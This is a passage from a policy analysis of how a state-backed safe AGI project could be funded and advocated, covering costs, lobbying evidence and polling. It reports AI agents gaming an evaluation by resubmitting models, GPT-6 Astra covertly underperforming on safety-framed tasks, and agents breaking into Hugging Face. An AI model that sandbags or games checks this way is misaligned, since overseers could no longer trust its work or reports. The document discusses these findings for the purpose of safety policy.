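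The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The methods also worked on a test the agents had not known about and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. This comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

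Each agent also cost only about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. At $4 an hour, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960 per failure, plus the cost of the graphics chips.

Another of their experiments is closer to what a safe AGI project would need. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten failures, so the result is weak evidence about overall alignment, but it is some evidence that each generation of AI could help align the next.

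By Levin and Maas's signs, researchers can already use a lot of money on failures they know how to measure, because experiments on these are quick, agents can try many ideas at once, and computing power can partly replace people. But agents cannot reduce a failure that nobody has learned to measure, and some failures may appear only after an AI has worked alone for days, which makes each experiment slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability.

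A sponsor would also have to trust the agents. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope that it would score higher by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but they note that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* describes a more worrying problem that OpenAI found with its GPT-6 Astra model. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when OpenAI presented coding tasks as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. In most of the real work sessions where researchers had first noticed the problem, Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly. The model may have treated the tasks as suspicious and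 done them poorly instead of refusing openly. Whatever the cause, a project that relied on such a model would make faster progress on capabilities than on safety.

### Evidence that nobody can confirm the result

Even if a project reduced every known failure, the sponsor would want to know whether its AI was safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the best recent example of an attempt to answer this. The company argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that they were very unlikely to be severely misaligned without the company noticing, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most cases. It concluded that the risk was low. It acknowledged, among other limitations, that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, and that their capabilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grew.

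In October, METR published an assessment of this argument by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

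The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Their conclusion is still a serious problem for anyone advocating a safe AGI project, because the project would aim to build more capable models, and limited capability was the main reason to think the existing models were safe.

Better testing would help, but OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet. The company relies on more limited tests, and in one study the models that did better in a test also tended to do better in real use. Cotra (2026), however, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught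 models to do well on the tests.

Specialists who view today's models quite differently can still agree about this gap. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, is more alarmed. According to a summary of his lectures, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he thinks that no proposed fix can yet be relied on. He would put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

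An advocate can therefore promise progress on known failures, but not a date for a safe superintelligence. Better ways to test dangerous models would be a reasonable early goal. In a 2023 proposal for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond called the understanding of how powerful AI could go rogue "immature at best", but expected continued testing to improve it greatly. A sponsor that paid in stages, as in Belfield's plan, could wait to fund a more capable model until outside reviewers had found the previous model's safety case adequate. Under that rule, the sponsor would have withheld the next payment after METR's review.

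### Safeguarded AI

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, one of the more ambitious technical plans. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 plan by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the Centre for Future Generations, describes the programme's aim as making it mathematically impossible for an AI system to act outside specified limits. Bengio joined the programme as scientific director in 2024, before he founded LawZero.

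In this approach, engineers build a mathematical model of the system the AI will work in, such as an electricity grid, and state precisely what must never happen there. The AI then proposes an action with a proof that the action stays within those limits. A much simpler program checks the proof, and the action goes ahead only if the proof is valid. The operator has to trust the checking program, the stated limits and the mathematical model, rather than the AI.

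A mathematical proof that an AI system is safe would give a sponsor much stronger evidence than tests. AI's recent success in mathematics should also make such proofs easier to produce. However, a valid proof about an inaccurate model guarantees nothing about the real world. Engineers can model a power grid fairly well, but nobody has a mathematical model of everything a superintelligence could do to human society. This approach will probably make AI safe for particular industries long before it can make a general system safe, which might suit a minister who wants to show results.

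### What three projects would cost

The smallest project considered here is a laboratory that studies alignment without training frontier models. Unit costs from a plan by Juijn and colleagues allow a rough estimate of its cost. They budget about €122,500 in chips, networking and buildings for each Nvidia GB200 "superchip", which contains two AI chips, and €500,000 a year for each member of staff.

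*Illustrative estimate.* Suppose that a laboratory has 150 staff and 2,000 superchips. Over three years:

- equipment and buildings cost €245 million;
- staff cost €225 million;
- energy and other running costs, scaled down from the same plan, come to €25 million.

The total is about €0.5 billion. This laboratory could repeat the experiments on small models many times. It would need a company's cooperation to work on a frontier model. Chen and colleagues could work on one because two of them were at Anthropic.

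The European institute that Juijn and colleagues propose would be about 60 times as expensive. They estimate that it would cost €31.5 billion over three years, within a range of €30–35 billion. The largest items are €13 billion for 200,000 superchips, €6.5 billion for buildings and cooling, €5 billion for networking and €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff. Energy would cost €1.5 billion and other operations €1 billion. Their assumed electricity use and price give an energy cost of about €0.9 billion instead, but the difference is only 2% of the total.

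They chose this size in 2024 so that the institute could compete with the leading companies in 2026, but the budget now looks small. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, about five times as much as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic would spend nearly $12 billion a year on this computing alone, roughly the institute's entire annual budget. If company spending keeps growing, an institute that takes three years to build will open far behind the leading companies.

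Juijn and colleagues do not expect Europe to beat American companies by using the same methods. They would divide the computing power among three to ten research programmes on neglected approaches to trustworthy AI. If the programmes failed, the institute could rent its chips to companies and universities. That makes the plan less risky for a finance minister to fund, but it does not give Europe the lead that MacAskill wants a safe AGI project to have.

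*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), published by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the budget of a frontier project by assuming that the United States spends the same share of GDP as it did at the peak of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. The Manhattan Project's share was 0.4%, which would now be $122 billion a year. The Apollo figure is based on NASA's whole budget at its peak, which was 0.8% of GDP and would now be $244 billion a year.

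They then calculate how large a training run the higher sum would buy:

1. The government spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going on hardware.
2. Each dollar initially buys chips that can do 22 billion operations a second, and this improves by 30% a year.
3. A simpler number format doubles the chips' speed.
4. The chips run for 100 days at 40% of their full speed.

The result is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The size of the run is proportional to the budget, so a budget the size of the Manhattan Project's would buy half as many operations. Berg and Ho also projected Nvidia's sales to American companies, which gave 3 × 10²⁹. They settle on 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times what OpenAI used for GPT-4.

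The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think that gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply this if the government used its emergency powers to prioritize the project. A project approved now would miss their date. They also warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply, that such a large order would push up prices, and that developers have to run some preparatory experiments one after another however much money they have.

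The estimate covers computing power and includes no separate budget for alignment. If the sponsor reserved a quarter of the $122 billion a year for safety research, as Petropoulos and colleagues suggest for their European institution, about $92 billion would remain for everything else, and the training run would shrink accordingly.

### How the sums compare

Governments have committed money to several related programmes. The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute with other funders, gives grants for alignment research and had about £27 million by February 2026. In the United States, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with an order that compared it to the Manhattan Project. It uses AI and the Department of Energy's supercomputers to speed up scientific discovery, not to build AGI or make AI safer. The department announced $320 million for it that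 December. The European Commission has offered €800 million over three years for AI supercomputers through EuroHPC, and in 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for larger "AI gigafactories", which would combine public and private money.

The last column of this table shows how long each sum would fund the European institute at €10.5 billion a year. The assumed exchange rates are $1.15 per euro and $1.30 per pound.

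| Project or commitment | Sum | What the sum covers | Time it would fund the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Alignment Project | £27 million | Research grants | 1 day |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | ARIA's commitment | 2 days |
| Genesis Mission | $320 million | Funding announced in December 2025 | 10 days |
| Safety laboratory | €0.5 billion | Three years, illustrative | 17 days |
| EuroHPC AI supercomputers | €0.8 billion | Three years | 4 weeks |
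| Anthropic's computing | $8.95 billion | First half of 2026, all uses | 9 months |
| EU AI gigafactories | €20 billion | Public and private money | 1.9 years |
| European institute | €31.5 billion | Three years | 3 years |
| Frontier project, Manhattan scale | $122 billion | One year | 10 years |
| Frontier project, Apollo scale | $244 billion | One year | 20 years |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | $740 billion | Planned capital spending in 2026 | 61 years |

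The figure for the four technology companies is the sum of the spending plans that Fortune reported in October 2026, using the top of the range for Alphabet and Meta. It includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI, and the companies are competing with each other, so nobody could spend it all on one training run. Even so, it is six times the annual cost of a Manhattan-scale project and slightly more than an Apollo-scale project would cost over all three years.

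The sums for alignment are much smaller. The illustrative laboratory would cost a government about 16 times as much as the whole Alignment Project and would still be a small item in a national budget. An advocate who is unsure whether researchers could use more money would do best to start with alignment funding.

### Whether only states can pay

The private sector can now afford a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which Levin and Maas expected to be effectively beyond its means. By Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, enough to pay for a year of such a project. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest computing contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. That is more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue at its mid-2026 rate, so it is relying on growth or on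 its investors to pay for them.

Advocates should therefore stop telling governments that only they can afford AGI. A state can do things that a company cannot, such as giving a project priority for electricity, forbidding rivals to train larger models, or combining computing power that competitors now own separately. Berg and Ho estimate that combining it would alone give the largest American project four to five times as much computing power. This would cost less than buying new chips, but the companies would resist it.

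A government that delays a state project could later train a model as capable as today's for much less money, but it may have to spend more than it would now to reach the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year. At that rate, and with prices unchanged, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $37 million three years later. But the leading companies use better algorithms too, and they have also been increasing their computing power. Berg and Ho cite a trend in which the largest training runs grew fourfold each year.

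How falling training costs affect a project depends on what the sponsor wants. A laboratory that can learn what it needs from last year's models gets cheaper to run every year, but a project that needs a monopoly gets harder to protect because more companies and countries can afford to train a dangerous model.

### Whether talent is the tighter limit

Salaries are a small part of these budgets. Staff account for 14% of the European institute's cost. The same 3,000 people at the same pay would cost about 1.4% of a Manhattan-scale budget, so a frontier project could offer salaries several times higher with little effect on its total budget.

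Hiring is difficult because there are few suitable people and most already have well-paid jobs. According to figures Juijn and colleagues collected in 2024, Europe educated 12% of top-tier AI undergraduates, but only 71% of AI researchers who went to graduate school there stayed to work. More than 13% left for the United States. Google DeepMind was offering some researchers millions of dollars in shares. The Centre for Future Generations recommends hiring a few famous scientists first to attract the others, as the British and American AI safety institutes did with Geoffrey Irving and Christiano.

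Alignment probably has a worse shortage of researchers than AI as a whole. Reserving a quarter of a Manhattan-scale budget for it would provide about $30 billion a year, more than 800 times the total funds of the UK's Alignment Project. The field seems unlikely to have enough experienced researchers to spend that much well.

AI agents could do some of the work. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents human ideas to start from, the results were no better, so experienced researchers may already add little to finding fixes for measurable failures. But people still have to decide which failures to measure and whether to believe the results, and Astra's poor work on safety tasks suggests that they will have to check the agents closely. The work may need fewer people than the European plan assumes, but they would need better judgement, and more money cannot quickly increase the number of such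 people.

Many of these people already work on safety at the leading companies. A state project that hired them away would leave fewer to work on the models the public uses, unless the companies joined the project. Before asking for billions, an advocate could address part of this problem by identifying the few dozen researchers the project would depend on and collecting letters for the sponsor from those willing to join.

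## Making the case to ministers and legislators

An advocate with a costed plan and letters from willing researchers still has to explain the project in a short meeting, often to someone who knows AI only as a chatbot. No published study seems to have tested how officials respond to a request for a safe AGI project. The closest evidence comes from a campaign to prohibit superintelligence, experiments on American state legislators, and surveys.

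### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. It began approaching UK parliamentarians in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes how its staff got meetings. They first looked for members interested in AI, but this was slow, so they started writing to everyone. They kept writing to those who didn't reply, and ended each meeting by asking which colleagues might be interested.

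Between 80% and 85% of the parliamentarians they met were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones".

Each briefing lasted about 45 minutes. García Martínez began by showing the parliamentarian the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company heads called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. She let the parliamentarian read the names, because a stranger from a campaign group has little authority to say that AI could kill everyone. She then explained that developers train AI systems on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, so nobody fully understands how the systems work. She ended by arguing that engineers must show that a bridge is safe before it opens, and that AI developers should have to do the same.

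She then asked the parliamentarian to support a public statement that cites the 2023 warning, describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Staffers and MPs who saw a draft predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, a third of the lawmakers she had met had signed.

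In a follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports that the first ten supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50, supporters began to introduce colleagues. She also recalls a parliamentarian interrupting her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now suggests next steps earlier in the meeting. An advocate of an AGI project needs an answer to that question too. A backbencher cannot fund a laboratory but can question a minister or propose an amendment.

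By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. It also puts the share of unconvinced politicians who signed after a meeting at 48.5%.

ControlAI has since taken the method abroad, where it uses the British signatures to persuade lawmakers that the subject is respectable. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees met 18 members of Congress (about 3%) and staff from more than 90 offices over a similar period. ControlAI also says it has helped people send their representatives more than 195,000 messages.

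American staff seem to know as little about AI as British ones. García Martínez quotes another advocate who met the director of a congressman's local office in 2025 and had to supply material explaining what a data centre is.

### What the signatures are worth

Nearly all of these figures come from ControlAI or people close to it. lgonza and a co-author disclose that they belong to a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found and that works with ControlAI. They compared the campaign with eight others in Britain. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or roughly 45 a year. ControlAI gained signatures about twice as fast, on a much less familiar subject. This is good evidence that ControlAI recruits quickly, but Zero Hour asked parliamentarians to back a particular bill, which may be a bigger commitment.

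It is also unclear how much the briefings changed anyone's mind, because ControlAI did not compare the lawmakers it briefed with similar lawmakers it did not brief. Those who accept a meeting about AI risk may already be worried about it. Over the same period, AI became more capable and more prominent in the news, which could have changed lawmakers' views without the briefings.

Even a sincere signature is little evidence of whether a lawmaker would support a safe AGI project. Lawmakers who sign the statement are calling for regulation, not for a prohibition or a project. Andrea Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder, says the organisation aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence. A lawmaker who shares that aim could well vote against a state project to build AGI.

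Most of the people ControlAI briefed also don't control budgets. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and AI companies or their allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. Advocates who need Treasury money would have to reach the ministers the industry already meets.

Political scientists have run the kind of comparison that ControlAI lacks. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, describe four experiments in two American state legislatures. In the first, an unpaid advocate for veterans and a member of the legislature's own staff each briefed randomly chosen legislators in person. Both gave the same information about bills to help veterans. Legislators publicly backed:

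- 16.3% of the bills when nobody had briefed them;
- 13.5% of the bills the advocate had briefed them on;
- 26.7% of the bills the staffer had briefed them on.

Part of the staffer's success was luck in which bills he was assigned. After allowing for this, Camp and colleagues estimate that his briefings raised support by about four percentage points. The advocate's briefings had no detectable effect. In the other three experiments, a college lobbyist or the head of a trade association sent information to about 200 legislators, again with no detectable effect.

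Zelizer had earlier briefed about 75 legislators while working as an unpaid intern for a group of them. In an interview for *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (Grossmann, 2022), he estimated that it took 20 briefings to gain one extra cosponsor for a bill. The effect on legislators who shared an office with someone he had briefed was about 60% as large. At those rates, 100 briefings would win about five cosponsors directly and three more among officemates.

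ControlAI's rate of one in two is far higher, but signing a statement is easier than sponsoring a bill, and Zelizer counted only the support his briefings added. Legislators knew more about veterans than they do about AGI, so a first briefing on AGI might change more minds. These experiments still give advocates a good reason to brief committee staff and government scientists first, because legislators may believe the same facts more readily from a colleague.

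### Which argument to lead with

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested whether politicians will listen only to arguments about China, as advocates often assume. They emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and those sent to a control group only described the organisation that sent them. Some stressed technological competition and others stressed ethics. The researchers measured who clicked on a link, or registered for or attended an online seminar.

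Expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, compared with the control group. The emails about ethics did as well as those about competition. Schiff and Schiff's later article, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), gives the example of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. His story was as engaging to both parties as one about competition between the United States and China.

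A click shows much less commitment than a vote, and the researchers sent the emails in late 2021, before ChatGPT. Still, the result should encourage advocates of a safe project, because it suggests they can get attention without describing AI development as a race, which would make it hard to pause later.

Research on the public gives less support for arguments about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. The researchers work for campaign groups and a think tank, and their method ranks messages but doesn't show whether any of them changes behaviour.

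Talking about extinction does not seem to distract people from other problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Hoes and Gilardi, who found that stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about current harms. Tone also matters. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a frightening message raised their estimates of the risk most, but a more hopeful one increased support for regulation more, partly by convincing them that regulation could work.

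Real incidents may persuade people who distrust experts. In July and August 2026, the polling firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals rated a script as they listened (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The first version cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second version replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both groups then found catastrophic risks much more plausible. The groups were small and not randomly assigned, and news about AI changed between the rounds, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

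None of these researchers tested an argument for building AGI. A minister who worries about jobs will probably want to pay for retraining, and one who worries about children will want rules for chatbots. Either might think a state AGI project would make the problem worse. An advocate can use these concerns to get a meeting, but has to explain loss of control to justify the project.

### What officials already think

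Surveys of officials are rarer than surveys of the public, and the best ones are old. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 504 in 2023, after the release.

| Local officials who agreed that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
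| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Opinion among Republicans moved by 25 percentage points in a year, so an advocate should not treat an early refusal as final. Many officials also had no firm view. Just over half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and about a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect the chance of war between great powers.

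Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states in 2021 and 2022 for *How New Issues Become Polarized*. Only about 2% of those invited replied, so legislators already interested in AI may be overrepresented. They also followed several AI bills through state legislatures. Both parties supported early bills partly because neither had yet claimed the issue as its own, and because academics whom both sides trusted spoke in favour. Agreement became harder when AI became linked to issues the parties already fought over, and when legislators moved from study groups to stronger regulation.

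An AGI project would be a large federal programme with power over private companies, and such proposals divide American parties. Jacobson and colleagues describe how campaigners avoid these fights by placing a bill in a less partisan policy area. Protecting model weights from foreign spies would be one such area, but a defence committee that funds security may also expect the project to produce weapons.

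### Demonstrations

Legislators can also see dangerous AI for themselves. Aesop Academy (2026) reports that a Department of Homeland Security research centre and the House Homeland Security Committee held a closed briefing for all House members on 22 April 2026. Researchers showed them frontier models without safeguards, and the models readily produced instructions for making bombs, carrying out mass-casualty attacks and breaking into computers.

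It is hard to point to anything Congress did as a result. Members reacted more strongly in September, after the attack on Hugging Face. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Republican Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack, and that Senator Bernie Sanders planned a briefing for members of both parties.

This fits the Engagious result, since legislators may discount a demonstration prepared for them. The April demonstration was also about people misusing AI. A legislator who has watched a chatbot explain how to make a bomb might demand better safeguards from the companies, which would not require a public laboratory. To support an AGI project, a demonstration would have to show a model evading its developers' control, and then show research the project could do to address the problem.

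### Objections officials raise

García Martínez often met the view that AGI is speculation, from people whose own experience of AI was unimpressive. Advocates can cite recent incidents and progress, but a capable AI system does not prove that AGI is close, or that anyone would lose control of it. A better reply is that the first stage of a project is worth paying for even if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, in the way that governments prepare for pandemics. This argument can justify a safety laboratory but not spending $122 billion a year, and an official who is unsure about timing could reasonably wait before spending that much.

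Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes an April 2026 discussion where they disagreed in front of Congress. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill everyone, but still urged the government to fund safety research seriously. An advocate can point out that people with very different estimates of the danger support safety research.

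Altman and Bengio both signed the 2023 statement that ControlAI shows to parliamentarians, but they have chosen very different ways to develop AI. Presenting the statement as support for a state monopoly would be misleading.

**China will not stop.** Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that American rules would leave China free to continue, although most of them supported a binding international agreement. The usual reply is that a joint project could stay ahead of China while its members negotiated with Beijing. But staying ahead means continuing to race, and a six-month lead doesn't allow a long pause.

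Security gives advocates a better answer. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing American companies' model weights. If so, a careless American race helps China, and officials who fear China should want secure data centres as much as those who fear AGI do. But once the weights are secure, the officials who fear China may want to speed up.

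**Government is too slow.** Members of Congress say this themselves. Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, told the April discussion that he had no faith in Congress to put sensible safeguards in place. The designs by MacAskill and Belfield partly answer this objection, because companies would do the engineering. Advocates can also mention how quickly the United States built the atomic bomb, but that was in wartime, and Roosevelt had already spent two years deciding. A project would also have to react quickly if its tests revealed a danger. If several governments had to agree first, a good contractor or a large budget wouldn't speed up that decision.

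**It costs too much.** Even a small cost can defeat a popular proposal. One bill on which Zelizer briefed legislators would have let student military trainees keep their scholarships for longer. It would have cost around $500,000 in a state with a tight budget, and it failed. An advocate can ask for a cheap first stage, as CERN's founders did, and compare its cost with what technology companies spend, though a minister could conclude that the companies should pay. The request is honest only if the advocate also says what the later stages would cost.

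### Whether the people warning about AI profit from it

David Sacks, the White House's former AI and crypto adviser, makes the strongest version of this objection. In September 2026 Amodei and Altman called for the leading companies to slow down together. In a response reproduced by RedState, a conservative website, Sacks told them to go ahead, since they were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He accused them of wanting competition law suspended so they could form a cartel, and a government approval process that would override their liability for harm. He also said the evaluator METR was too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent.

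Economists call this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford approval procedures that would ruin a small competitor, and Altman reportedly cited an unproven Chinese threat when seeking public money in 2017.

García Martínez replies to similar doubts by naming people who gain nothing from the warning. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google to speak about the risks, and some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak about them. This is good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but it doesn't answer Sacks, because a sincere executive can still propose a rule that happens to protect the company. Sacks's argument also has a gap, since he says China is very unlikely to join an agreement, and that is one reason a company might hesitate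 to slow down alone.

RedState makes a related attack on ControlAI. It notes that the group helped with the British and American bills on superintelligence and has money from Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment in Anthropic and observes its board meetings. RedState also repeats a claim that ControlAI drafted the American bill, but the *Time* article it quotes in support says only that ControlAI wrote the British bill and was consulted on the American one.

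Politicians are entitled to know who funds a campaign that helps to write legislation. But it is hard to see how Tallinn would profit from this one, because a ban on superintelligence would stop Anthropic from building what many of its investors are paying for. The industry also spends much of its political money on the opposing side. García Martínez cites plans by technology companies and investors to spend up to $200 million against politicians they consider unsupportive of AI development.

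The objection is more serious for an AGI project than for a ban. If a government hired Anthropic or OpenAI to build AGI and forbade everyone else to try, the company that had warned about the danger would receive a monopoly and public money. An advocate could reduce this problem by disclosing all funding and by proposing open competition for the contract and a limit on the contractor's profit. Open competition and a profit limit would make the companies less willing to take part.

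### Public worry is not support for a public AGI

Politicians often ask what voters think. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which does research and polling on advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters online. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports how they chose between pairs of policies:

| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
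| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% |

Voters preferred a ban to no regulation, but they preferred standards to a ban. A poll that included only one of these comparisons could make the public look either eager for a ban or opposed to it.

Public opinion is broadly similar elsewhere. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in seven countries, including the United States, China and Germany, compared policies that differed in several respects. They generally put safety before innovation and preferred public oversight to self-regulation by companies.

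None of these questions asked whether a government should build AGI, and no published poll appears to have asked it. Voters who want the government to write the rules may not want it to own the most powerful AI. Some results suggest that they might object. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it, and many might feel the same about a government. That figure may overstate support, though, because agreement with a single statement tends to be higher than support in a choice between two policies.

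An advocate could commission a better poll for much less than the cost of a campaign. It should ask voters to choose between a government project, regulated companies and a ban, and give the likely cost of each and the best argument against it. If the government project came third, it would be better for the advocate to learn this before a minister did.

### The votes a US project would need

Wiblin reports that in the 2026 elections Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which a minority can use to block it. If the president vetoes the bill, Congress can still pass it with a two-thirds vote in each house. The table assumes that every member votes and that all Democrats support the project.

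| | House votes needed | House Republicans needed | Senate votes needed | Senate Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill | 218 | 0 | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto | 290 | Up to 40 | 67 | 11 |

It may be possible to persuade four Republican senators. Wiblin names three who have led efforts to act on AI (Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn) and guesses that others sympathise. But these three have pushed for limits on AI companies, not for a state laboratory. It is also optimistic to assume that every Democrat would vote for the bill, because those who want a ban may refuse to pay for AGI. If five Democratic senators refused, the bill would need nine Republicans to pass and 16 to override a veto.

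President Trump opposes binding regulation of AI, so he would probably veto a project that stopped companies from training frontier models. Overriding the veto would take the votes of a quarter of Republican senators and more than a fifth of House Republicans. Wiblin thinks strong safety rules do not yet have that much support in Congress, and he expects that getting it would take another incident at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face.

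The more promising route is a bill that the president can hardly refuse to sign, such as one that funds the government or the armed forces. The parties bargain over what goes into these bills, and Wiblin suggests using one to fund the government's AI testing body properly. An advocate could ask for a safety laboratory in the same way. The laboratory would cost about half a billion dollars over three years, which is small enough to be part of a larger bargain, unlike a project that costs $122 billion a year.

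Democrats could also try budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority. They have enough votes without Republicans, although the president could still veto the bill. The Senate's rules largely restrict reconciliation to taxes and spending, so the bill could probably pay for a laboratory but not forbid training elsewhere or give safety reviewers the power to stop the work.

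Whichever route succeeded, the president's officials would run the project. Senators can question and reject his nominees, and both houses can hold hearings or cut the project's budget the following year. With these powers, Congress can more easily stop a reckless project than make a reluctant administration run a careful one, so an advocate with 60 Senate votes still needs the president's support or a plan that can wait for the next president.

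## Persuading companies, investors and donors

Advocates who cannot persuade an administration can turn to private companies and their funders. DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence all raised early money partly by arguing that AGI would be dangerous and that careful people should build it. Their histories provide some evidence of how long a safety promise lasts once a laboratory needs more capital.

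### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, he spoke about approaches to building AGI at a San Francisco conference that August, and hesitated before saying the term "AGI". His early investors included Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. According to a *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, Hassabis hoped to manage the danger of AGI by gathering the best developers into a single team, so that there would be no competitors to race.

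Google, which had the computing power and cash that DeepMind needed, bought the company in 2014. Hassabis has said that the acquisition agreement barred any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology. The two companies also signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. 9to5Google, summarising Hodson's reporting, says this agreement gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built. On paper this was an unusual concession, because Google might not be allowed to control the technology it was paying for.

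Outsiders never learned exactly what the board could do or who sat on it. In 2021, talks about giving DeepMind more independence ended without a deal, and The Verge reported that a different board, made up mostly of senior Google executives, would oversee DeepMind's future work.

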